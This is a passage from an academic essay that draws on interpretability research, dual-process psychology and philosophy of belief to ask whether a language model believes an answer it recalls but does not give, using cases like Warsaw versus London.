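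"Success" means only that the gap moved in the intended direction. If New York led Paris by 5 points before the intervention and by 4.9 points after it, the intervention counts as a success, even though the model still answered New York. A random intervention would move the gap in the intended direction about half the time, so a 66.7% success rate is a modest effect.

The intervention also made the losing answer stronger than it had been. The result shows that the network can use a state with that content, which is more than decodability, but not that the state was affecting the reply at its original strength. To test that, you would have to remove the state and see whether the reply changes. Ortu and colleagues did something like this when they switched off heads in GPT-2 small, but those heads mostly acted against the copied word, so the test provides little evidence about support for the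 fact.

People can often report what they believe, so Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether the models could track how dominant each answer was. They showed a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 for how dominant one of its answers was, and asked it to label a new question without explaining what the labels meant. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers inserted the false answer's state into Gemma without changing the text, Gemma labelled the false answer "3" on 47% of questions, up from 17%.

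So the state can affect more than the reply to the original question. But the models could label how strongly an answer was present whether it was true or false, which is quite different from being able to say which answer they believe.

### Was the hidden answer ever a rival?

Some studies look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. Gekhman and colleagues list plausible answers to a question about a fact and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. They define the model's knowledge of the fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, while an internal score can use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external score by a statistically reliable margin.

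One of the researchers' questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probabilities put the correct answer higher in three of them, for a score of 0.375. A probe trained on questions about other things put both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for a score of 1.

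Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score was better in all three of their main models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, and it was 12.5% in a smaller experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

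The experiment doesn't show that these answers ever competed with the ones the model gave and lost. To score "Volvo Buses", the researchers gave the model the question together with that answer and read the resulting state, in a different forward pass from the one that produced "BMW". Someone who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may still recognise it in a list of four cities. That is good evidence that they had the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the right city had come to mind earlier and lost. Gekhman and colleagues draw a similar comparison with having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

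An answer with a probability near zero may still have been a rival, because one pathway could have strongly supported it before another component pushed it down.

We also don't know whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The model's accuracy was 21.2% with its usual method of taking the most likely next token each time. It rose to 23.7% when Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, and to 32.0% when they also added the correct answer wherever it was missing from the samples. A program outside the model chose the answer in both cases. They also asked each question in only one wording, although their definition of knowledge averages over rewordings, so the experiment doesn't test whether the knowledge is stable across wordings, as a belief should be.

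Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for the correct answer in the model's output probabilities instead. They found that it was often among the most probable candidates even when the model gave a wrong answer or said that it was unsure. Their metric, Hits@k, counts a hit when the correct answer is among the top k candidates, so with k = 5 an answer in fourth place would count. On this metric the models have considerably more factual knowledge than their accuracy suggests.

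This is closer to the Polish example, since the winner and the loser come from the same set of output probabilities. But a high rank is weak evidence that the model recalled the losing answer or nearly gave it. Warsaw could come second to London with a logit six lower, which would make London about 400 times as likely. Warsaw might also rank highly because it is a well-known Polish city, rather than because the model recalled it as the capital. It would help to know whether Warsaw outranks Kraków and which components raised its score.

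Tao and colleagues also found that prompts that let a model answer "unsure" can suppress correct answers it is less confident about. This finding is about the replies, so "unsure" may have outscored the correct answers without lowering their scores.

### Does the model mark the losing answer as true?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for truth tags and judged them by Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. They trained probes on the network's running total and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy and on use, since pushing a model's state along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. The tags met the uniformity condition, working across subjects, when the training data were varied enough. Coherence was only moderate.

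Coherence matters a lot for a losing answer, because a model whose tags are only moderately coherent might mark both "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "London is the capital of Poland" as true. A "true" tag on the Warsaw sentence would then be weak evidence that the model disagrees with its own answer. Mendozza and Søgaard take their results to support the view that language models can have beliefs on some undemanding philosophical accounts, which seems reasonable for standing beliefs. To apply the results to the losing answer, one would have to read the tag when that answer loses.

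Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, come close to doing this by reading the tag just after a model has made a mistake. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might say Hillary Clinton. In a separate conversation, they asked the model where Clinton was born. They kept only the mistakes that the model contradicted when answering such questions. Then they gave the model its original question and wrong answer again, let it continue writing, and checked whether it took the answer back.

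The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, retracting 26% of its wrong answers on questions like the one about the politician. Olmo2 7B retracted 1.5% of its wrong answers on questions that asked for the celebrity child of a little-known parent.

The model might internally mark "Hillary Clinton" as wrong and stick with it anyway, which would fit the belief reading. Or it might mark the answer as right at that moment, whatever it says about her birthplace elsewhere. To test which was true, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers from unrelated question sets and applied them to the end of the model's answer. The probes were poor at telling which answers were correct and much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Models tended to retract answers they marked as wrong and keep those they marked as right, even when the mark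 conflicted with what they knew.

Yang and Jia call this mark the model's momentary belief, and they showed that it affects behaviour. They computed the average difference between the models' internal states after correct and incorrect answers. When they subtracted this difference at the last token of an answer, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong alike. When they added it, retractions fell to nearly zero. This change in behaviour is a stronger result than a shift in the gap between two logits.

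Part of the effect comes from the model writing more after its answer. On the questions with two conditions, such as being a politician and being born in New York City, Llama stopped immediately after its answer 74% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time with the mark pushed towards "wrong". With the push, it often added details such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the mistake.

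But the push didn't make the model better at telling wrong answers from right ones. In another version of the test, the researchers added the word "is" after the answer so that Llama had to continue. The push then made it retract 97% of its wrong answers to these questions, but about half the answers it retracted were correct. Training Llama to retract mistakes worked better. It raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted from 26% to 85%, and its internal mark became a better guide to which answers were correct.

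These results count against the simplest version of the belief reading, on which the model is aware of the truth and says something else. In another conversation, the model could use the knowledge that Clinton was born elsewhere, but in this one the state that controlled its behaviour matched the answer it had given.

This case differs from the Polish one. To notice the mistake, the model has to recall where Clinton was born, which it may not have done in the pass that produced her name. For Warsaw, we are assuming that some pathway had already raised the correct answer's score. A model can also mark "Hillary Clinton" as wrong without believing any other answer.

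### One degree of belief or two?

If the model still holds the losing answer as a second belief, that belief should affect its behaviour somewhere. For example, a model might say London when asked for the capital but refuse to bet on it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether one belief can explain what a model does across a range of questions and decisions.

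The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. Each case involved an unknown yes-or-no fact, which was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or whether one version of a social science survey produced a higher average response than the other. They used 16 prompts for each case, three asking how likely the answer was to be yes and 13 asking for a decision.

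Some of the decision prompts worded the same choice differently. One told the model to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 10%. Another offered a bet that would gain 9 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. A third described missing a sick patient as nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who cared only about the expected result would make the same choice each time.

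Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's degree of belief that the fact is true. For each yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

log-odds of choosing yes = a + b × log-odds of z

The prompt determines a and b. Because b must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. If a is 1.39 and b is 2, the model chooses yes 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5.

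The researchers then estimated z for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one barely changed the predictions for any model in any area.

This counts somewhat against a second belief. If one state guided what a model said and another guided its bets, two numbers should have predicted its behaviour better than one. But none of the three areas Smolin and Wilder tested makes a memorised fact compete with a false sentence for the model to copy. The models also wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and the method uses only what they wrote in the end, so it could miss a competition within a single forward pass.

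One number can also represent a losing answer. If a model considered only London and Warsaw, and its degree of belief that the capital is London were 0.73, its degree of belief in Warsaw would be 0.27. Warsaw would be the less favoured side of a single uncertain opinion. We can't get these figures from the probabilities of the two words alone, but Smolin and Wilder offer a better way to estimate them. For the strongest models, asking for a probability captured more than 90% of the predictive power of all the model's other answers combined.

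The degree of belief can also change as a model reasons. In a follow-up with two models, the researchers sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case, then five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A losing answer might therefore have won if the model had reasoned differently.

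### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. A claim that someone merely accepts also affects what they do, can come up in many subjects, and has to fit reasonably well with other things they accept. An internal state could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief. Philosophers tell belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence but otherwise stay much the same across contexts, while what we accept depends on what is at stake.

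A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false gets no examples of this difference. It may not even be detecting truth, because the label "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the sentences labelled true. This is a serious problem for treating Mendozza and Søgaard's tags as beliefs, although their steering results show that the tags affect behaviour. Yang and Jia's momentary mark has the further problem that it often conflicts with what the same model says in another conversation, which makes it a poor candidate for belief by Friedman and Duede's criterion.

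Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues varied both the evidence and the instructions, so their results bear on this even though they weren't testing for acceptance. Crediting the false answer to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post, which is weaker evidence, shifted the difference in dominance towards the false answer by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. Telling the model to treat the user as authoritative, instead of to trust its own knowledge, shifted it by 0.49 and 0.14.

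The instruction gives the model a reason to answer as the user wants, but much less reason to think the user is right. Dominance therefore moved at least twice as far for a mostly practical reason as for better evidence, which makes it more like acceptance than belief. The comparison is rough, because the instruction was blunt and the difference between the sources was fairly mild.

The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested behaved more like believers. The prompts changed the costs and payoffs but kept the facts of the case the same, and a single degree of belief still predicted the decisions well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes at a degree of belief close to the threshold the prompt called for. Changing the stakes changed the model's decisions but didn't seem to change what it thought was likely. The stakes were only points in a prompt, and it isn't clear that a model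 cares about them. But the evidence doesn't depend on probes, and it comes from behaviour in varied circumstances, which is what Friedman and Duede say researchers need.

Researchers could try the same method on the Polish prompt. They would keep the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", attribute it to more and less reliable sources, and ask the model both to name the capital and to bet on each city at different odds. Suppose the model answered London but consistently bet on Warsaw, and changed its bets only when the evidence for London improved. Warsaw would then be functioning much like a belief, even though the model gave a different answer. If the model bet on London as readily as it said it, the points that recall added to Warsaw's score would look more like support for a candidate answer than a belief.

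## Can one system hold two contradictory beliefs at once?

If a model believes the answer that lost, it may also believe the answer that won. With the Polish prompt, we can avoid this conclusion by treating London as a slip, like the geography teacher's, and Warsaw as the model's only belief. The Seattle case is harder because nothing misled the model. If it believes anything on the subject, it presumably believes that Seattle is the capital. It can also believe that Olympia is the capital only if one system can hold two contradictory beliefs at once.

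Some psychologists think that people hold two contradictory beliefs whenever a quick intuition survives a careful argument against it, and some philosophers think that ordinary minds contain several systems of belief that can disagree. Their work is the best support for the view that a language model believes an answer it recalls but doesn't give.

### Two kinds of thinking

Most people know at once that a car is heavier than a bicycle, but they have to work out whether 437 is divisible by 19. Dual-process theories explain the difference by positing two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberative. Theorists usually describe the fast kind as automatic and associative, and the slow kind as controlled and rule-based. The psychologist Keith Stanovich named them System 1 and System 2 in 1999, but Evans and Stanovich (2013) note that the distinction is ancient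 and that many authors drew it independently.

Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, distinguishes dual-process theories in which both kinds of thinking run in parallel from those in which the fast kind supplies a default answer that the slow kind may or may not correct. A person could have two finished answers at once if both kinds run in parallel, but if the slow kind corrects a default, the new answer might replace the old one.

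### Linda and the two lines

Sloman (1996) argued in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* that people have two separate systems for drawing inferences, one that uses a network of learned associations and one that manipulates symbols according to rules. His main evidence was that people sometimes believe two contradictory answers to one problem at the same time.

The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice. Participants had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In some versions more than 80% chose the feminist bank teller. If the question is about probability, that answer is wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a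 bank teller.

Sloman reported that even after he followed this argument and accepted it, he still sensed that the feminist bank teller was more likely. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the same experience as having a homunculus in his head that kept shouting at him to read the description.

Sloman compared the Linda problem with two visual illusions to show that the two answers are present together. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even after you have measured both. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube in which either of two squares can appear to be the front face, but never both at once. Sloman asked five colleagues which illusion the problem was more like, and all five chose the Müller-Lyer.

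In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a different door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Most people think switching makes no difference, but on the usual assumptions it wins two times in three. Sloman and his colleagues found that they could see the problem only one way at a time, as with the cube. Sloman concluded that people hold the contradictory answers simultaneously in the Linda problem but not in this one.

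In *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, the philosopher Joshua Mugg (2013) sets out an argument that people have more than one reasoning system. According to the argument, a single system would never produce contradictory answers to the same question at the same time, but people sometimes do have such answers.

When a language model is asked for the capital of Washington, one pathway in the network may favour Seattle and another Olympia. If a person can believe both answers to the Linda problem because different processes arrive at them, a model could believe both answers about the capital. It wouldn't stop believing the answer is Olympia just because Seattle had a higher total score.

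### How much depends on the definition

Sloman defines a belief as "a propensity, feeling, or conviction that a response is appropriate", and adds that it need not be strong enough to act on. By this definition Gould still believes that Linda is probably a feminist bank teller, even though he would give the correct answer in an exam and bet on it.

Gould feels drawn to the wrong answer, but he denies it, wouldn't act on it and wouldn't use it as a premise. He believes it only under Sloman's definition, which counts the feeling as a belief. Sloman doesn't always seem to follow that definition himself. Under it, someone who looks at the Müller-Lyer lines believes that one is longer, because they surely have a feeling that it is. Sloman's 1996 paper appeared to treat the illusion as evidence for two reasoning systems, but in a 2002 chapter he took it to show only that perception and knowledge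 are separate.

Mugg (2015), in *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, calls the definition too broad, because someone with a vague feeling that a claim is true needn't believe it. He says a belief must at least be able to contradict other beliefs and combine with them to form new ones. For example, someone who believes that Olympia is the capital of Washington and that state governors work in their state's capital can conclude that Washington's governor works in Olympia.

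Sloman's definition makes the belief reading almost automatically true of a language model. The 7.5 points for Olympia are a propensity towards a response, too weak in this case to produce it. But the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and Spokane, another city in Washington, might get a 4. If any propensity counts as a belief, the model also believes that Spokane is the capital, and there is no clear cutoff. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' broad definition has the same problem.

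Sloman's conclusion depends less on the definition than the belief reading does. He wanted to show that people have two reasoning systems, and a strong feeling that persists after someone accepts an argument against it might be evidence for that, whether or not we call the feeling a belief. But if we replace "believes" with "feels drawn to" in the belief reading, all that remains is what defenders of the candidate reading already accept.

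### Other ways to have two answers

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied to Sloman that a person can feel the pull of two answers without having two reasoning systems. The question in the Linda problem may itself be ambiguous. They cite studies in which 30% to 40% of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, which is a natural reading next to the other option. Another 18% seemed to think the question was how likely Linda was to be a feminist if she was a bank teller. On either reading, the popular answer can be sensible. Someone who gives it and later accepts the experimenter's argument may have answered two different questions correctly.

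Gigerenzer and Regier found other causes of conflict in other problems. In some reasoning tasks, the popular answer follows from one formal theory, such as Bayesian statistics, and the official answer follows from another, so the conflict is between two sets of rules. The right answer to the Monty Hall problem depends on assumptions about how the host chooses a door. Gigerenzer and Regier say that many people find both solutions reasonable at once, but Sloman's colleagues reported otherwise. Introspection seems a poor guide to whether two answers are present together.

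Their point about ambiguity applies well to the Polish prompt. "What is the capital of Poland?" could mean the real capital or the capital according to the text above. Warsaw answers the first question and London the second, and a model can believe without contradiction that Warsaw is the capital and that the user wrote "London". A model with support for both answers might be unsure which question the user is asking. The Seattle case doesn't have this ambiguity.

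In his 2013 paper, Mugg accepts Sloman's definition for the sake of argument, but argues that none of Sloman's examples shows that people hold the two answers simultaneously. Someone can think that the feminist bank teller is more likely, hear the explanation, change their mind, and drift back to the first answer a moment later. Even a person who says "Yes... no, wait... yes" may have only one reasoning process that is unsure about a step. Mugg gives little weight to Sloman's colleagues' reports of their own experience, because they were experts who knew the theory.

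He also argues that some of the examples contain no contradiction. In one of Sloman's experiments, participants had to assume that every piece of electronic equipment has a made-up property called magnetic picofluctuation, then rate from 0 to 1 how convincing it was that every piece of audio equipment has it. The average was 0.89, even among people who agreed that audio equipment is electronic. For kitchen appliances it was 0.76. Sloman thought that people were judging by similarity while also accepting the logical argument for a rating of 1. Mugg suggests that they were unsure of the unstated premise that all audio equipment, or every kitchen appliance, is electronic. A microphone stand isn't, and neither is a hand-operated egg beater. When Sloman stated the premise, the average rose to 0.99, and 23 of 27 participants gave every valid argument a 1.

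This isn't conclusive, because in a pilot study Sloman found that people still gave an average of 0.96 when they had judged the premise to be certain. But it is a good reason to be careful with a losing answer that has a substantial score. A model that gives Olympia 38% may have a single opinion that includes uncertainty about one step, such as whether "Washington" in the question means the state.

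Mugg proposes one reasoning system instead of two, which works in different modes, like a mixing board with several switches and sliders. It can be fast or slow, associative or rule-based, and it can change its settings halfway through a problem. His account would be wrong if two reasoning processes running at the same time produced contradictory beliefs, so he designed an experiment to test for this.

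An experimenter would split people who get the Linda problem wrong into two groups. One group would hear an explanation of the mistake, and the other an equally demanding explanation of an unrelated puzzle, such as Monty Hall. Both would then take the Stroop test, which asks people to name the ink colour of a printed colour word, such as "red" in blue ink. If the old intuition about Linda persists as a belief, the first group must keep suppressing it, which should tire them and make them slower or less accurate at naming colours than the second group.

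Mugg offered this only as a sketch, and it assumes, as psychologists used to, that effortful self-control drains a limited resource. When 23 laboratories tested that assumption together in 2016, they found almost no effect. It is also hard to infer belief from suppression. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat, and it would be odd to call those words beliefs.

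### Signs of conflict in people

Other researchers have found better evidence that a rejected answer leaves traces in human thinking. The psychologist Wim De Neys tests whether people who give an intuitive wrong answer notice that something is wrong. In a 2013 study with Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé, he used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

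The researchers also gave people an easier version of the puzzle, in which one item cost a fixed amount instead of that much more than the other, so the obvious answer was correct. People who got the original puzzle wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easier version. So they seem to have registered a conflict while giving the wrong answer, which partly answers Mugg's complaint about timing.

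But a person can suspect that "10 cents" is wrong without having thought of 5 cents, let alone believed it. De Neys now also thinks that the correct answer is often an intuition too, and that it conflicts with a stronger intuition before any slow reasoning starts. If so, two answers can compete without the two systems Sloman argued for.

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel studied what happens to childhood intuitions after people learn the science. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), they asked 150 college-educated adults to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", had the same truth value in science and in everyday intuition. Others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", used similar concepts but were true in one and false in the other. People were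 slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects tested, including astronomy, mechanics and genetics.

Part of the old view evidently survives and interferes. It seems better to say that we used to believe the sun goes round the Earth and that the old idea still slows us down a little. Sloman's definition implies that we all still believe it, but an adult who takes a fraction of a second longer to answer doesn't plan sea voyages or explain the seasons on the assumption that the Earth stands still.

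Warsaw's position in the model is the reverse of the old intuition's, because Warsaw is the answer the model learned over long training, and it loses to a false sentence the model has just read. We would be much more willing to say that a person still believes an answer if they normally relied on it and a passing remark had distracted them from it. This favours a standing belief about Warsaw, as in the teacher's case, but it doesn't settle how to count the 6 points in the forward pass.

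### What simultaneity proves in a forward pass

Mugg's objection is hard to answer for people because nobody can see both answers in the brain at one moment, but researchers can see both in a model. Yu and colleagues did this by splitting both cities' scores into contributions from each head. The recall and copying pathways may add their parts at different depths, but by the last layer the running total includes both unless a later component has cancelled one. In the invented sum, the total contains 6 points for Warsaw and 9 for London at the same time, which is more like the two lines than the cube.

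Sloman wanted to infer separate systems from simultaneous answers, so finding such answers in people would have been the important step for him. Finding them in a network adds much less, because everyone already accepts that a network has many components that do different things. We want to know whether those components' contributions are beliefs, and two contributions can occur at the same time without being beliefs.

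A doctor might notice that a patient's fever suggests flu and that his lack of a cough counts against it. She considers both symptoms at once, but she doesn't believe both that he has flu and that he doesn't. She is weighing evidence before reaching one conclusion. The sum of contributions in a forward pass could work the same way. Recall would count in favour of Warsaw, the prompt would count in favour of London, and the only conclusion would be the final distribution over both.

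To show that a model holds two beliefs, we would need to find that support for the losing answer persists after the conclusion, as the look of the lines persists after someone measures them. Researchers could test whether, after the model writes "London", its recall pathway still favours Warsaw when the text returns to the Polish capital. To meet Mugg's condition that beliefs combine with other beliefs, that support should also affect related conclusions.

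The existing results suggest that in many cases little of the losing answer persists. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' models gave the false answer, they usually retained almost no trace of the true one. Llama, when told to defer to the user, came closer to the pattern of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. The models that Yang and Jia studied mostly marked their wrong answers as right, whereas De Neys's human participants had some doubts about theirs.

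Dual-process theory also fits a single forward pass less well than it first appears, because the recall and copying pathways are both fast and neither deliberates. The competition between Warsaw and London in one pass is more like De Neys's conflict between two intuitions. A few more layers of the same pass are not much like a person stopping to check, although the reversal that Hu and colleagues found between the middle and late layers of OLMo-2 looks a bit like slow thinking correcting an intuition. The reasoning that a model writes out over many passes is a better parallel for slow thinking.

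Some psychologists and philosophers defend a view named after Spinoza, on which people automatically believe whatever they consider and reject it only afterwards. Someone who reads that dogs are made of paper would believe it for an instant, while still believing that they aren't. Applied to models, this view would count too much as belief. A model that read "The capital of Poland is London" would believe it while still believing that the capital is Warsaw, and a model that read a novel would believe every claim in it. Mugg points out that even on this view, different processes form the two beliefs at different times, so it doesn't give Sloman a case where two answers to one problem are worked out together.

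### Fragments

A system with only one kind of reasoning can still hold contradictory beliefs if its beliefs are fragmented. David Lewis gave the standard example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis proposed that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that he used different fragments in different situations. He never put all three beliefs together, so he never concluded that the street and the railway were both parallel and at right angles. When he noticed the conflict, he corrected it.

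Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that this arrangement can be good for creatures like us. If we tend to believe our senses or other people too readily, keeping a new belief apart for a while helps stop a mistake from spreading to our other beliefs. A deployed language model has a crude version of this protection. A false sentence in a prompt can affect the current conversation, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model still answers "Warsaw" when the next user asks for the capital of Poland.

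Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe fragmented minds by listing which information is available for which purpose. Someone asked for an English word that ends in "mt" may be stuck, yet immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. The information is available for checking the word but not for finding it, so it would be a mistake to say simply that the person knows the answer or doesn't. Similarly, in Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example, the correct manufacturer was available when a probe scored it, though the model hardly ever produced it.

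The recall pathway and the copying pathway don't fit the definition of fragments well. Fragments guide behaviour in different circumstances, while these pathways compete over the same reply in the same pass. Lewis could keep his contradictory beliefs because he didn't bring them together, but the model weighs Warsaw against London every time it adds up the scores. A fragment is also a coherent body of many connected beliefs, whereas attention heads support particular words, and some support the recalled answer on one prompt and the copied answer on another.

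Fragments might still exist at the level of the whole model. Suppose a model says Warsaw when asked directly, says London after the false sentence, and says Warsaw again when asked whether the sentence was correct. One could say that a body of belief about Poland guides the first and third replies and something else guides the second. Yang and Jia's cases look even more like fragmentation, since the models contradicted their own mistakes in a separate conversation.

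This supports attributing to the model a standing belief that it doesn't use in the conversation where it makes its mistake. It doesn't support attributing an occurrent belief, so it gives rather little support to the claim that the losing activation is a belief. If the Warsaw fragment is inactive when the model says London, the 6 points may be a sign that the fragment exists. If the fragment is active but outscored, the model isn't fragmented in Lewis's way.

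Fragmentation is also too easy to invoke. If we can add a new fragment for every odd reply, we can explain any inconsistent behaviour. The explanation is useful only if it makes further predictions, such as which questions will lead the model to answer Warsaw again and whether it will then also recall the Vistula and the Polish parliament. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one degree of belief predicted behaviour about as well as two is slight evidence against fragmentation. Explanations of self-deception that posit fragments must also make further predictions, though in those cases one fragment is supposed to have a motive for keeping the other out.

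### Stating a fact and checking it

Anthropic researchers found something inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that could allow this kind of division. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. It says yes, and it says no if the question has "red" instead. The researchers expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

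One set of attention heads responds when the stated colour fits the banana, and another responds when it clashes. When Kamath and colleagues altered the input to these heads, adding "red" and reducing "yellow", the model changed its answer from yes to no. Changing a no into a yes required a larger change to the input. They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a claim, so that a single mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can tell that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without working out the product.

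The same heads seemed to check arithmetic. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model appeared to use its ability to recognise numbers that go up in fives, without clearly computing the sum first. The researchers take this as evidence that models have separate mechanisms for producing and checking answers.

MIT Technology Review reported the finding in early 2026. In its article, Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compared the model to a book that says on page 5 that the best food is pizza and on page 17 that it is pasta. He said it makes no sense to ask what such a book really thinks. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, a model's mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming that statement aren't connected, and it might be a category error to expect a model to be coherent in the way people are.

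This goes further than the original experiment. Kamath and colleagues traced how one model checks a few simple statements, but they didn't test a case in which the model says one thing and judges another to be true. They say more work is needed to learn how general the mechanism is. The book comparison also leaves out a difference that matters for belief. Page 5 has no effect on page 17, but parts of a model add to the same running total and can change each other's effects.

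Separate mechanisms don't by themselves mean separate beliefs. The geography teacher uses one process to recall the capital of Poland and probably a somewhat different one to mark "Warsaw" correct on a pupil's test, but we say that she has one belief and uses it in two ways. We would start to doubt this only if the two processes gave conflicting answers, for example if she regularly taught that the capital was Warsaw and regularly marked it wrong.

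Researchers could test this in the Seattle case by taking a model that answers Seattle to the plain question and asking it, in fresh conversations, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington and whether Olympia is. If it reliably said no to Seattle and yes to Olympia, there would be good reason to think it believes Olympia is the capital, at least when checking an answer. They could then alter the stored information behind those verdicts and see whether Olympia's score in the original forward pass also changes. If it did, that score would be an effect of something that works like a belief elsewhere. If only the verdicts changed, the score would have come from another source, perhaps just from how often Olympia and Washington appear together.

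## Does the Stroop task show that a losing answer is only a candidate?

Mugg wanted to use the Stroop test to detect hidden beliefs, but the test may be the best example of someone computing an answer without believing it. In the test, which John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people see a word such as RED printed in green ink and find it surprisingly hard to ignore the word and name the ink color.

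In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) report that people typically take 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name the colour of a row of Xs. A conflicting word slows ink naming by about 100 milliseconds, while a matching word speeds it up by 20 to 50. The ink colour has almost no effect on how fast people read the word.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that the strength of each process matters more than which one finishes first. People read words faster than they name colours, but speed alone doesn't explain why the word interferes. If it did, showing the colour early enough should slow reading. Two psychologists showed people the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still didn't slow their reading.

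### A network with two pathways

They built a small network to show how this could work, with one pathway for ink colours and one for words. Each pathway has an input unit for red and another for green, which feed a layer of intermediate units. Both layers feed the same two output units, "red" and "green".

Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, because people get much more practice at reading colour words than at naming colours. The extra practice gave the word pathway stronger connections. They never showed the network a word and an ink colour together during training.

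Two more units represent the tasks, one for naming colours and one for reading words. Each intermediate unit has a fixed input of −4, and switching on a task unit cancels it in that task's pathway. The network adds up an intermediate unit's inputs to get x, then converts x to an activation between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x).

The word RED sends 2.63 to its intermediate unit. If the task is to read the word, x is 2.63 and the activation is 0.93. If the task is to name the ink, the handicap stays, so x is −1.37 and the activation is about 0.20. The same calculation for red ink, which sends 2.20, gives these results:

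| Signal | When the task calls for it | When the task is the other one |
|---|---|---|
| The word RED | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Red ink | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The instruction to name the ink therefore weakens the word signal but doesn't eliminate it. An ignored ink colour produces a weaker signal than an ignored word and has weaker connections to the output units, so it hardly affects reading.

The two signals compete at the output. Each response has a running total that starts at 0. At every step, the network adds 0.1 times that response's lead over its rival, plus some random noise, and the first response to reach 1 becomes the reply. In an invented example, green ink on its own gives "green" an activation of 0.8 and "red" 0.2, so "green" gains about 0.06 a step and needs about 17 steps. If the word RED changes the activations to 0.7 and 0.3, "green" gains only about 0.04 a step and needs about 25. The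 ignored word affects how fast the response comes, but in Cohen and colleagues' words it is "not sufficient to determine which response is made".

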